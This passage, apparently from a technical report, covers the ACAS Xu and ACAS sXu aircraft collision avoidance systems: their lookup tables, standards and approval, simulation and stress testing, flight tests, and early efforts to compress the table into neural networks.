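
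The smaller table had 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. At four bytes per number, that is 2.4 GB, consistent with the "over 2GB" that Julian and colleagues give. Multiplying by 180 gives about 430 GB for the full table. Julian and colleagues call the smaller table the "original" and calculate their compression ratios relative to it.

Boniol and colleagues describe a larger version. It consists of five tables, one for each previous advisory, and the grid in each has

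10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 ≈ 89.8 million states.

The five tables together have about 449 million states and 2.2 billion numbers, nearly four times as many as the table from 2016. Boniol and colleagues report that the horizontal tables take up several gigabytes.

The system also reads the two versions differently, because the 2016 table holds scores and the 2026 tables hold costs. Both papers use the entry at the nearest grid point, whereas Katz and colleagues describe ACAS X as interpolating between grid points. There were other versions in between, including Run 3, whose well-clear function Wu (2018) tested.

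A size or error rate for "the ACAS Xu table" therefore means little unless the version is clear. A neural network that perfectly reproduces the version it was trained on may still differ from another version.

### The standard

Two RTCA committees were involved in the ACAS Xu standard. SC-147, founded in 1980, wrote the TCAS II standard and has worked on ACAS X with EUROCAE's group WG-75 since 2013. SC-228 writes DO-365, the general standard for detect-and-avoid systems, and ACAS Xu has to comply with it.

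RTCA published the 1,935-page *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (DO-386) on 17 December 2020. EUROCAE published the same standard as ED-275, which it dates to 31 March 2021, though one catalogue gives December 2020.

Volume I of DO-386 contains the performance requirements and tests, and Volume II contains the algorithms, written in the programming language Julia. DO-386 prescribes the algorithm, whereas DO-365 leaves that choice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's equipment must reproduce the expected results in a suite of test encounters, and its software must follow DO-178C, the general standard for aviation software.

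An appendix to Volume II describes four optional changes:

- a different altitude below which resolution advisories stop
- scaling the encounter geometry before the lookup, which makes the system alert earlier or later
- correcting horizontal advisories for wind
- letting the crew designate an aircraft for special treatment, as in ACAS Xo

The test suite covers none of these changes, so a manufacturer that adopts one has to make its own case that the result is safe. Replacing the table with a neural network would depart further from the standard than any of these changes.

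The committees have planned a revision, DO-386A or ED-275A, to cover the terminal area. According to RTCA's *SC147 WG75 Minutes* (2024), the system would alert in a narrower region there but at longer range, and would issue only vertical advisories. The members called the schedule aggressive, partly because many of them were also working on ACAS Xr. EUROCAE lists ED-275A as a draft with a target date of 30 June 2026. The FAA's June 2026 list of RTCA documents in progress omits the revision but includes ACAS Xr and the next edition of DO-365.

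### Approval and use in 2026

In the United States, the FAA issues instructions to manufacturers as Technical Standard Orders (TSOs) and approves their equipment under these orders. An FAA official told the joint committee in October 2024 that the order for detect-and-avoid systems, TSO-C211a, would include ACAS Xu.

TSO-C211a took effect on 26 February 2026, more than five years after RTCA published DO-386. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems* reports that a companion order for airborne radar took effect the same day. Robert Rose, who heads the aviation company Reliable Robotics, said the radar order includes a class designed to support ACAS Xu.

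The FAA expects to finish an advisory circular on detect and avoid in June 2028. It is the only item still outstanding for DO-386 on the agency's June 2026 list. According to RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026), Steve Horvath of the avionics maker Garmin asked about such delays and said that publishing equipment orders before the matching installation guidance could cause inefficiency. The FAA's representative answered that circulars take longer.

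Boniol and colleagues write that the ACAS Xu tables are certified and encode the logic "used in operation". The FAA's dates suggest a more limited status, at least for American civil aviation. RTCA has approved the standard that contains the algorithm, but manufacturers could not get equipment approved under TSO-C211a until February 2026.

International rules are further along for airliners than for drones. In 2022, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, made ACAS Xa and Xo an accepted alternative to TCAS II through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. In Europe, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Vehicles* treats ACAS Xu as one of two candidates for remotely piloted aircraft on instrument flights, alongside EUDAAS, a detect-and-avoid system developed in Europe. ED-275 cautions that ACAS Xu will need to be reassessed as European requirements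 for such systems mature.

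## ACAS sXu for small drones

ACAS Xu is designed for aircraft with a transponder, an ADS-B transmitter and contact with air traffic control. A small delivery or survey drone usually has none of these and cannot carry much equipment. ACAS sXu adapts the ACAS X method to these drones. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it with the FAA, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

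### What small drones can do and carry

Small drones climb slowly. Deaton and Hansman (2019) reviewed more than 600 drone models in *Investigating Collision Avoidance for Small UAS using Cooperative Surveillance and ACAS X* and found a mean climb rate of 720 ft/min, less than half the 1,500 ft/min of a standard TCAS II climb. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives slow climb rates as one reason ACAS sXu, like ACAS Xu, advises turns. Deaton and Hansman found that turn advisories led to frequent alerts, but thought these might be acceptable on a small drone.

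Sensors are a harder problem. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) says that most avoidance systems need special sensors that are difficult to fit on small drones, and presents a camera-based alternative. In 2018, MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked the US communications regulator for permission to test a small radar from Fortem Technologies for this purpose. ACAS sXu made its first test flights at Griffiss Airport in New York around the same time, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (2018).

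Sources differ on which drones count as small. Some descriptions of the ACAS X family give a wingspan below 50 ft, while *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023) gives a weight limit of 55 lb. DO-396, the RTCA standard for ACAS sXu, sets a maximum dimension of 25 ft and no weight limit. It uses the term "smaller" uncrewed aircraft to avoid confusion with the legal category of "small" uncrewed aircraft, which has a 55 lb limit.

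### Smaller distances

ACAS sXu works with smaller separation distances than ACAS Xu:

| Boundary | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Well clear, ACAS Xu (en route) | 4,000 ft | 450 ft |
| Well clear of crewed aircraft, ACAS sXu | 2,000 ft | 250 ft |
| NMAC with a crewed aircraft | 500 ft | 100 ft |
| NMAC between two smaller drones | 50 ft | 15 ft |

The well-clear distances for ACAS sXu come from F3442, a specification by the standards organisation ASTM International for drones that fly slower than 100 knots. Unlike the well-clear definition for large drones, its definition has no time threshold, because the aircraft approach each other more slowly.

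Lower speeds also reduce the sensor range a drone needs. A drone at 60 knots and a light aircraft at 120 knots close head-on at about 300 ft per second, so the drone needs a range of about 7,600 ft to detect the aircraft 25 seconds before they meet. For two aircraft at 200 and 250 knots, the range would be about 19,000 ft. But the slower pair would still cover the last 2,000 ft in less than seven seconds, so an alert has to come well before the drone reaches the well-clear boundary.

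Two small drones at the same height can pass 400 ft apart without danger, but the usual definition would count this as an NMAC. The cylinder that defines an NMAC in DO-396 has less than 1/600 of the usual volume. DO-396 sets no well-clear distance between smaller drones, because it treats collisions between them as less likely and less serious than collisions with crewed aircraft. Avoiding other drones is an objective in the standard rather than a firm requirement. DO-396 suggests that drones could coordinate by exchanging messages or through a drone traffic management service, but does not specify how.

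*Demonstrating ViSafe* also questions whether the advisories suit this task. Most avoidance systems, designed with large drones in mind, give simple advisories, but a small drone flying among many others may need a finer choice of manoeuvres.

### The drone gives way

ACAS Xu coordinates with other aircraft so that they do not turn or climb into each other. DO-396 instead requires the small drone to always give way to crewed aircraft and large drones, which should not react to it. The standard therefore prohibits the small drone from carrying a transponder or an ADS-B transmitter, which would make it visible to the other aircraft's equipment. It also assumes that a pilot cannot see a drone less than 25 ft across.

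The reasoning is that two aircraft are more likely to collide if both manoeuvre without coordination than if only one manoeuvres. Coordination would also solve this, but it requires more equipment. The assumption about visibility can fail. For example, a pilot might see a drone's bright strobe light and turn in the same direction as the drone.

Deaton and Hansman studied the opposite arrangement, in which the drone and the crewed aircraft can detect each other electronically and both act. They measured safety by the risk ratio:

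risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without the system)

Both probabilities are per encounter. If 100 of 10,000 encounters end in an NMAC without the system and 20 do with it, the risk ratio is 0.2. Deaton and Hansman found risk ratios below 0.02 when both aircraft took action. Their result applies to the airspace around major US airports, where nearly all aircraft must carry transponders. Under DO-396, drones lose this benefit but can carry lighter and simpler equipment.

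### Tracking and choosing a manoeuvre

Hague's MITRE article *Preventing Mid-Air Collisions Earns Drone Team Prestigious Award* describes two modules in ACAS sXu. A surveillance and tracking module works out where other aircraft are and how they are moving, and a threat resolution module uses these tracks to choose a manoeuvre. The system can then steer the drone automatically or alert the remote pilot.

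DO-396 requires an ADS-B receiver. If the drone might meet aircraft that do not broadcast their position, it also needs at least one sensor that can find them, such as radar. Under the standard, the sensors and both modules can be on the drone, on the ground or divided between the two. Unmanned Airspace's *Lincoln Labs’ airborne collision avoidance system wins research award* mentions running ACAS sXu as a remote service. This saves weight but depends on a radio link, so the manufacturer must plan for the link failing.

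ACAS sXu can advise climbs and descents as well as turns. It has only one type of alert, used both to keep the drone well clear and to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu needs more than one type because it has to comply with DO-365, the general detect-and-avoid standard, which ACAS sXu does not have to meet.

Romani de Oliveira and colleagues, who work at Boeing, obtained version 4.1 of the ACAS sXu software from the FAA. They report that it has the same core algorithm as ACAS Xu but different lookup tables. They call these tables large but don't give a size, and the figures for ACAS Xu may not apply.

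Manufacturers will be able to examine the algorithm in detail. In September 2023, the agenda of the committee behind the ACAS X standards included approval of the Julia source code as a supplement to each standard (RTCA, 2023). RTCA's *SC-147/WG-75 October 3, 2024 Plenary* (2024) recorded that buyers of an ACAS X standard would soon have access to the code.

### Obstacles and terrain

Drones often fly close to the ground, where descending to avoid an aircraft could cause a collision with a hillside or a mast. R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, an entry for an industry award, says that ACAS sXu avoids aircraft and drones "in the presence of obstacles and terrain". The DO-396 standard defines this ability more narrowly. A manufacturer can supply data on terrain and obstacles, which the software treats as stationary aircraft. The standard calls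 this terrain awareness rather than terrain avoidance, because the designers did not optimise the algorithm to avoid terrain and obstacles.

Real aircraft take priority over these stationary ones. If the only way to avoid a helicopter is to fly towards a hill, ACAS sXu can accept the risk of hitting the hill, because losing a small drone is less serious than hitting a helicopter. ICAO's rules for crewed aircraft put terrain first, since hitting the ground would kill the people on board.

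### DO-396 and the ASTM specification

F3442 specifies how safe a small drone's detect-and-avoid system must be and leaves the design to the manufacturer, while DO-396 specifies one such system, ACAS sXu. ASTM approved the first edition of F3442 in 2020, and in December of that year RTCA (2020) announced that the two organisations would work together on ACAS sXu. RTCA's committee SC-147 would write the equipment standard, and future editions of F3442 would again cite ACAS sXu as a possible implementation.

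RTCA's oversight committee approved DO-396 for publication two years later, according to RTCA's *Standards Oversight Committee Acts on Emerging Technologies and Safety Oversight* (2022). Like the ACAS Xu standard, it has one volume that sets requirements and one that describes the algorithms. It does not cover airspace where the risk of meeting crewed aircraft is highest, including the high altitudes where airliners cruise.

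ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), the next edition of F3442, names ACAS sXu in a footnote as the intended "reference architecture", an example of a design that should meet the specification. Manufacturers may use another design. The edition uses two risk ratios to assess any design, one for NMACs and one for losing well clear. The second ratio ensures that a system resolves part of the danger early instead of leaving everything to a last-second manoeuvre.

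The 2023 edition of ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* covers only encounters with crewed aircraft. The 2025 edition adds a measure for collisions between drones, which follows the small NMAC in DO-396, but leaves the required level of safety to later work. It also rules out its own use as the basis for an FAA Technical Standard Order, which is the kind of order that cites standards like DO-396.

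### A test with four aircraft

F3442 assumes a drone meets a crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues tested ACAS sXu in much denser traffic. They simulated four aircraft in an area about 20 km across, with up to 122,416 combinations of starting points and destinations. In the runs below, all four flew at 500 ft and could only turn. After avoiding each other, they had to resume course and reach their destinations, a phase the standards do not cover.

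The researchers compared ACAS sXu with DAIDALUS, NASA's detect-and-avoid software, which follows DO-365. In some runs they ranked the aircraft, and each ignored alerts about any aircraft ranked below it. A run counted as a timeout if an aircraft had not arrived after 1,000 seconds.

| System and separation distance | Ranking | Extra fuel | Runs with aircraft closer than 2,000 ft | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
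| DAIDALUS, 4,000 ft | no | 9.7% | 0.0065% | 1.6% |
| DAIDALUS, 2,000 ft | yes | 1.3% | 11% | 0% |
| ACAS sXu, 2,000 ft | no | 20.7% | 4.1% | 0.16% |
| ACAS sXu, 2,000 ft | yes | 10.9% | 20% | 0.0018% |

Romani de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that DAIDALUS performed much better on almost every measure. The first row exaggerates its advantage because DAIDALUS was set to keep the aircraft twice as far apart. With the same distance and with ranking, DAIDALUS still lost separation about half as often and used less extra fuel. ACAS sXu kept the aircraft apart more reliably without ranking, possibly because ranking conflicted with its own rules for encounters with several aircraft.

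The test is a limited comparison because ACAS sXu could not climb or descend and the two systems have dozens of parameters that do not correspond. The researchers call the comparison "just notional".

ACAS sXu was also far slower to simulate. One run took 78 seconds on a single processor core, compared with 0.065 seconds for DAIDALUS without ranking. At that rate, running all 122,416 combinations on one core would take about 110 days. ACAS sXu is slower partly because it needs several messages to update a single track, and each message requires another call to the software. Neural networks that imitate detect-and-avoid software run faster, but the researchers found none that could handle more than one intruder.

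### Whether it fits European airspace

EUROCAE published the ACAS Xu standard under its own number. But for ACAS sXu, it asked its working group on uncrewed aircraft to assess whether the system in the American standard "would be implementable in certain airspace", given certain European constraints (EUROCAE, 2024). The consultation notice links this assessment to a separate European standard for detect and avoid at very low altitude, which the group was already drafting.

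The final report, ER-032, appeared in November 2024. EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2024) says the report examines whether ACAS sXu is feasible in the European Union and compatible with U-space, the EU's framework of airspace and digital services for drones. The announcement does not say whether the group found the system suitable. EUROCAE sells the report to non-members for €100, according to its *European Industry Position Report on RTCA SC-147 ACAS sXu* (2024).

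### Adoption

After DO-396 was complete, Hague and Unmanned Airspace both reported that the FAA was still developing the policy and procedures for approving the use of ACAS sXu.

There is little evidence of commercial use, and it often refers to ACAS X in general. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Ensuring UAV Safety with ACAS X Collision Avoidance Technology* describes Sagetech's small ACAS X processor, which the company has tested on several types of aircraft. Defense Advancement's *Detect-and-Avoid Project Hits New Milestones* reports that Vigilant Aerospace is using its FlightHorizon PILOT system, whose commands comply with the ACAS X standards, in a project for the US Air Force. Neither description specifies ACAS sXu, so either could refer to ACAS Xu.

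The use of DAIDALUS is better documented. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium, UPS and Raytheon have built a version of it into UPS Flight Forward, a drone delivery system. The US Naval Air Systems Command has added it to a ground-based detect-and-avoid system and approved the system for use in military airspace.

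## Testing ACAS Xu in simulation and in flight

Developers of ACAS X simulate millions of encounters to estimate how often two aircraft that follow the ACAS Xu table will collide, because inspecting the table's entries does not show this. They also fly a few hundred encounters with real aircraft, mainly to check that the simulated sensors, pilots and manoeuvres resemble the real ones.

### Unresolved and induced collisions

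As with ACAS sXu, the usual measure of safety is the risk ratio. A ratio of 0.2 means the system removes 80% of the risk of an NMAC.

The NMACs that remain can be unresolved or induced. An unresolved NMAC would have happened without the system too. An induced NMAC happens only because an aircraft follows an advisory. Analysts can tell them apart by simulating each encounter with and without the system, using the same starting positions and the same random manoeuvres.

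The risk ratio adds the two together, so a good ratio can hide induced NMACs. In this invented example, engineers simulate 10,000 encounters with two versions of a table:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs without the system | 100 | 100 |
| Unresolved NMACs | 15 | 5 |
| Induced NMACs | 5 | 10 |
| All NMACs with the system | 20 | 15 |
| Risk ratio | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Version B has the better risk ratio, but it induces ten NMACs in encounters that would otherwise have been safe, twice as many as version A. These ten make up two thirds of the NMACs that remain with version B. An authority that saw only the risk ratios would approve version B without asking why it induces them.

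### How a simulation campaign works

An encounter model generates the starting positions and speeds for each simulated encounter. Every second, the program adds errors to the sensor measurements, passes the noisy measurements to the tracker and looks up an advisory. The simulated pilot responds after a delay, and the program moves both aircraft. At the end, the program records any NMAC, alert or reversal.

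Estimating the probability of an NMAC reliably requires many simulated encounters. If the probability is 0.0174%, then 600,000 random encounters produce about 100 NMACs, and the estimate typically has an error of about 10%. To get more NMACs from the same number of runs, analysts use importance sampling. They simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic, then give each one a smaller weight in the result.

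Suppose 1% of real encounters are close, and analysts simulate 1,000 close and 1,000 ordinary encounters. Close encounters make up 50% of the sample, so each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary encounter has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 50 close encounters and no ordinary ones end in an NMAC, the estimated probability is 50 × 0.02/2,000 = 0.05%. Without the weighting, it would be 2.5%.

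A poorly chosen sample can make the estimate unstable. In this example, a single NMAC in an ordinary encounter would count as much as 99 in close ones and triple the estimate. Katz and colleagues describe a remedy called the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sample over several rounds of simulation.

A simulation needs separate models of the sensors, the pilot and the radio link. *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (Serres, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes a campaign at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that simulated all three, including interruptions in the link between the drone and its pilot. The campaign tested DAIDALUS and left ACAS Xu for future work. In these simulations, the drone could tolerate an interruption of up to three seconds, the limit in the standard for such links.

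Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, quote results from Lincoln Laboratory for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners:

| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC probability, correlated encounter model | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% |
| NMAC probability, second encounter set | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% |
| NMAC probability, third encounter set | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% |
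| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 |
| Encounters in which the aircraft cross in altitude | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 |
| Reversals | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 |

ACAS Xa reduced the probability of an NMAC by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. The reduction was largest in the third set, where NMACs were far more common. These percentages compare two systems, so they are not risk ratios, and they don't separate induced NMACs from unresolved ones.

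### Simulations of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is harder to simulate than ACAS Xa because the remote pilot has to interpret well-clear guidance as well as follow advisories.

*The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) cites tests in which real pilots used an early version of ACAS Xu in a simulator. The pilots took 17 seconds on average to respond to well-clear guidance, including the time to talk to the controller. They responded to advisories in 2.8 seconds on average, but some took more than 10 seconds. They followed 94% of the vertical advisories and 94% of the first horizontal ones. By the fourth update to a horizontal advisory, they followed fewer than half, apparently because the updates were so frequent.

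The main safety evaluation of ACAS Xu, by Owen and colleagues in 2019, used radar recordings and encounter models. Stroeve and colleagues point out that it did not describe how the simulated remote pilots behaved, although their behavior strongly affects the results.

Stroeve and colleagues ran their own simulations with the tables from the published standard. Two drones, both with ACAS Xu, flew at 120 to 140 knots towards the same point at 8,000 ft. They combined four crossing angles with different speeds, climbs and descents to make 72 encounters, and ran each one once with perfect sensors and ten times with sensor errors. The simulated pilots followed the well-clear guidance, the advisories or both. They usually responded after 4.5 seconds, or after 14.5 seconds if they consulted a controller.

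To measure how close the drones came to an NMAC, the researchers divided the horizontal distance by 500 ft and the vertical distance by 100 ft, and took the larger result. For example, drones 1,000 ft apart horizontally and 300 ft apart vertically score 3. The lowest score during a run is its "NMAC multiplier", and a value below 1 means an NMAC occurred. The table gives the lowest multiplier for each group of runs.

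| What the pilots followed | Delay | Lost well clear, perfect sensors | Lost well clear, sensor errors | Lowest multiplier, perfect sensors | Lowest multiplier, sensor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and advisories, both dimensions | 4.5 s | 1.4% | 0.8% | 5.34 | 5.21 |
| Guidance and advisories, turns only | 4.5 s | 13.9% | 11.8% | 7.55 | 0.27 |
| Advisories only, both dimensions | 4.5 s | 75.0% | 69.4% | 4.15 | 2.87 |
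| Advisories only, turns only | 4.5 s | 87.5% | 89.2% | 2.53 | 0.43 |
| Guidance only, both dimensions | 14.5 s | 9.7% | 4.2% | 0.55 | 2.49 |

The drones rarely lost well clear when the pilots reacted quickly and followed every instruction. When the pilots only turned, sensor errors led to at least one near mid-air collision (NMAC), with or without the well-clear guidance. This matters for the neural networks because they copy only the horizontal table. But the lowest multiplier with sensor errors comes from ten times as many runs, so an extreme value is more likely.

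Stroeve and colleagues did not intend these runs as a full validation of ACAS Xu. The encounters are not a weighted sample of real traffic, so they cannot be used to calculate an overall risk ratio. They also cannot show whether the system induces NMACs, because all 72 would end in an NMAC without it. The four-aircraft simulations of ACAS sXu have a similar limit, since they counted losses of 2,000 ft separation rather than NMACs.

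Some of the drones avoided each other but could not get past. In one run, each simulated pilot turned back towards the planned route as soon as the guidance allowed, which triggered new guidance to turn away. The drones were still weaving five minutes after they should have passed, and together they flew an extra 53,400 ft horizontally. Stroeve and colleagues call this a livelock and doubt that human pilots would keep turning back and forth for so long. With the longer delay, the same two drones did pass each other. They also passed in seven of the ten runs with sensor errors, which disturbed the repeating pattern.

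### Searching for the likeliest failures

Random simulation estimates how often NMACs happen, but it yields few examples for engineers to study. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee of NASA and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for the most likely ways to reach an NMAC.

The method treats the test as an MDP, but with the roles changed. The search program chooses the disturbances, such as a pilot's next turn or climb, and the collision avoidance system reacts to them. The program tries to maximise a total reward for the whole flight path:

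*R* (if an NMAC occurs) or −*d* (if not) + Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ)

*R* is a bonus, *d* is the smallest distance between the aircraft, and *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability density of the disturbance at time *t*. The term −*d* guides the search towards closer passes before it has found any NMAC. The sum of logarithms gives likelier events a higher score. A path to an NMAC that needs three manoeuvres with a probability of 0.01 each has a sum of −13.8. A path that needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 0.001 has a sum of −6.9, so it scores higher.

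The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of the choices it has tried and spends more runs on the promising branches. It controls only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so it can test finished collision avoidance software without access to the software's logic or internal state.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS Xa prototypes while the FAA was still developing the system. In their first experiment, two aircraft carried ACAS Xa with perfect sensors, and their pilots always complied after a fixed delay. The search found an NMAC in 18 of 100 encounters. Because the program searched for the worst outcome from each starting position, this figure is not a failure rate. An NMAC may still have been possible in the encounters where the search found none.

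Most of these NMACs had several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the first advisory but before the pilots reacted, so one aircraft began its climb from below the other. ACAS Xa reversed the advisory, but because of the pilot's delay, the reversal came too late. Other cases involved fast turns, sudden climbs towards the other aircraft, or pilots who first did the opposite of the advisory. Lee and colleagues considered such behaviour very rare in real operations.

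With three aircraft, the search found NMACs in 25 of 100 encounters, and some revealed a flaw in the coordination between aircraft. Because aircraft coordinate in pairs, one can get conflicting messages from the other two. That aircraft normally stays level while the others fly around it. In these encounters, all three got conflicting messages, so they flew at the same vertical rate and closed in on each other. The ACAS X team already knew about the problem and was working on it.

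Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ended in an NMAC with ACAS Xa but not with TCAS. They started from 2,700 encounters, kept the ten highest-scoring paths for each, and found 28 such NMACs among the 27,000 paths. When they searched for NMACs with TCAS but not with ACAS Xa, they found 39.

In one of the 28 cases, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 ft per second. ACAS Xa advised both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. It then strengthened the advisories in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. The TCAS simulation produced no advisory and no NMAC, so ACAS Xa appears to have caused this NMAC. The tests covered only vertical advisories, so they do not show how the turn advisories of ACAS Xu can fail.

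### Flight tests with large drones

*ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests* (Marston and Baca, 2015) documents the first series of flight tests, held at Edwards Air Force Base in California in November and December 2014. NASA used Ikhana, a civilian version of the Predator B drone. According to Design World, two remotely piloted aircraft flew against various crewed aircraft in a wide range of encounters. The tests covered staying well clear and automatic collision avoidance, and included a Honeywell algorithm for combining sensor data.

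In 2016, industry teams in California tested the next version, Run 2, on a Predator B and on Northrop Grumman's Firebird, which had a safety pilot on board. A King Air acted as the intruder and recorded its GPS position so that engineers could check how accurately ACAS Xu had tracked it. AIN's *ACSS Among Teams Advancing Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft* quotes the head of the avionics maker ACSS, who said the results exceeded his expectations despite some "corner-case errors". According to the article, ACAS Xu might need a database of up to 16 GB, far more than TCAS units could hold.

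NASA ran a broader series of detect-and-avoid tests with Ikhana in the same year. *NASA Concludes UAS NAS Integration Flight Tests* (Rees, 2016) reports 19 flights in nine weeks.

In the summer of 2017, Ikhana flew 250 scripted encounters with Run 3 of ACAS Xu, which had new functions for staying well clear. Davies and Wu (2018) analysed seven of them in *Comparative Analysis of ACAS-Xu and DAIDALUS Detect-and-Avoid Systems*. The intruder was a small crewed aircraft. ACAS Xu ran during the flights, and the researchers later fed the recorded data to DAIDALUS to see what it would have advised.

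On average, ACAS Xu gave its first alerts about three seconds earlier than DAIDALUS, and noisy altitude data affected it less. When the drone was 300 ft above the intruder, small errors in the intruder's vertical speed sometimes made DAIDALUS predict a safe pass and drop its alert. ACAS Xu kept its alert in all of these encounters.

In several of the flight encounters, ACAS Xu also marked every available heading as unsafe without advising a manoeuvre, in one case for about 15 seconds. This was a fault because the detect-and-avoid standard requires a system to always offer the pilot a way out unless an NMAC is already under way.

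The other fault appeared when the drone flew east towards an intruder offset to the north. ACAS Xu advised a turn of 20° to the left, towards the intruder's side, although headings to the right were free. It increased the turn to 42°, then reversed it to 48° to the right. Davies and Wu suggest that the two directions scored almost equally at first, and that strengthening the left turn then scored better than reversing it, until a left turn could no longer work. The pilot deliberately ignored the advisories, so the flight did not show what would have happened if the drone had turned.

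NASA (2018) credits these campaigns with preparing for a flight in June 2018, when Ikhana flew in US civil airspace without a chase plane.

Later flights for the FAA studied the boundary between en-route and terminal airspace, which the 2020 ACAS Xu standard does not cover. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights*, a pilot about 50 miles away commanded a Cessna 208B on approaches to Hollister airport in California. A Cessna 182 flew converging paths as the intruder. Flying's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X* reports that the system's behaviour and output changed between the two types of airspace.

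### Flight tests with small drones

According to Lillian (2018), in *Key UAS Detect-and-Avoid System Tested Successfully in N.Y*, the first ACAS sXu flights at Griffiss Airport took place in October 2018. A small drone carried the software and a Fortem radar, which detected other aircraft during the flight. ACAS sXu used the radar data to issue advisories. The partners also ran the software as a cloud service and reported similar performance.

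Unmanned Systems Technology reports that some of the flights went beyond the pilot's line of sight, up to 1.34 nautical miles away. The announcement does not give the number of encounters or mention any faults. It is evidence that the radar, software and drone can work together, but not of how reliably they work.

Vertical's *Sagetech Avionics demonstrates true detect and avoid*, a company announcement, describes further flights with unreleased versions of ACAS sXu and ACAS Xr. Sagetech made these flights with the FAA's collision avoidance office to help validate the statistical models behind the simulations.

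### What flights can and cannot show

Flight tests check what engineers have to assume in a simulation, such as how noisy a radar track is, how long the data takes to reach the pilot and how quickly the aircraft turns. During the development of ACAS Xa, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct their simulation models. Katz and colleagues report that a separate nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations across the United States led to changes in the tracker and the traffic alerts.

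Flight tests cannot measure the probability of an NMAC. The 250 encounters flown in 2017 were not a random sample of real traffic, because test pilots follow scripts that keep the aircraft safely apart even if the system fails. A random sample of that size with no NMACs would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the probability was below about 1.2% per encounter. The simulated probability for ACAS Xa was about 70 times lower.

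## Replacing the ACAS Xu table with neural networks, 2016 to 2019

While some engineers were testing the ACAS Xu table, others were trying to replace it with a neural network a thousand times smaller. Kyle Julian, a doctoral student at Stanford, led this work with colleagues from Stanford, Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They presented a first network in 2016, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They posted an improved method in 2018 and published it in 2019 as *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Both papers cover only the horizontal logic, which issues turn advisories.

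### Was memory the obstacle?

Engineers had already reduced the table to 600 million numbers, but it still took up more than 2 GB. In 2018, Julian and colleagues called this too large for certified avionics. They knew of no formal limit for older equipment, but thought that anything under 120 MB would fit. Storing each number in two bytes instead of four had not noticeably harmed an early ACAS Xa table, but the same change would still leave the ACAS Xu table at 1.2 GB, ten times the target.

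They acknowledged that modern hardware can hold a 2 GB table, but they wanted logic that would run on computers already in service because certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive.

ACSS, which makes the T3CAS traffic computer that ran ACAS Xu in test flights, described the problem differently. In 2017 its president, Terry Flaishans, told AIN that "the memory size itself is not an issue" and that the work lay in modifying the unit, qualifying it and validating the scenarios. In the same article, ACSS's programme manager said that the company had to update its hardware because of the tables. Both statements can be true if larger memory was easy to obtain but expensive to get approved. In that case, a network might avoid the hardware update, but engineers would still have to validate the logic and show that the network agrees with the table.

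Researchers still argue that the table takes too much memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) states that it needs at least 4 GiB, while the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB. The comparison is rough, because the GE figure comes from a 2018 source and a flight management computer is not a collision avoidance unit like the T3CAS. Boniol and colleagues give more direct evidence. They could not load their tables, which take up 944 MB each, on any of the small embedded computers they tested.

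Equipment for ACAS Xu has arrived slowly, but memory does not seem to be the main reason. L3Harris' *GA-ASI Selects ACSS’ Airborne Processor as part of Detect and Avoid System* (2019) announced an order for about 200 ACSS processors with TCAS II functions for General Atomics drones. L3Harris' *Airborne Detect and Avoid Solutions* (2021) gave 2022–23 as the date for certifying ACAS Xu on the T3CAS. The FAA's updated order for detect-and-avoid equipment, which was to include ACAS Xu, took effect only in February 2026. In May 2026, a brochure from GA-ASI, the General Atomics company that makes the MQ-9B drone, still listed TCAS II as the drone's collision avoidance system, with certification in progress.

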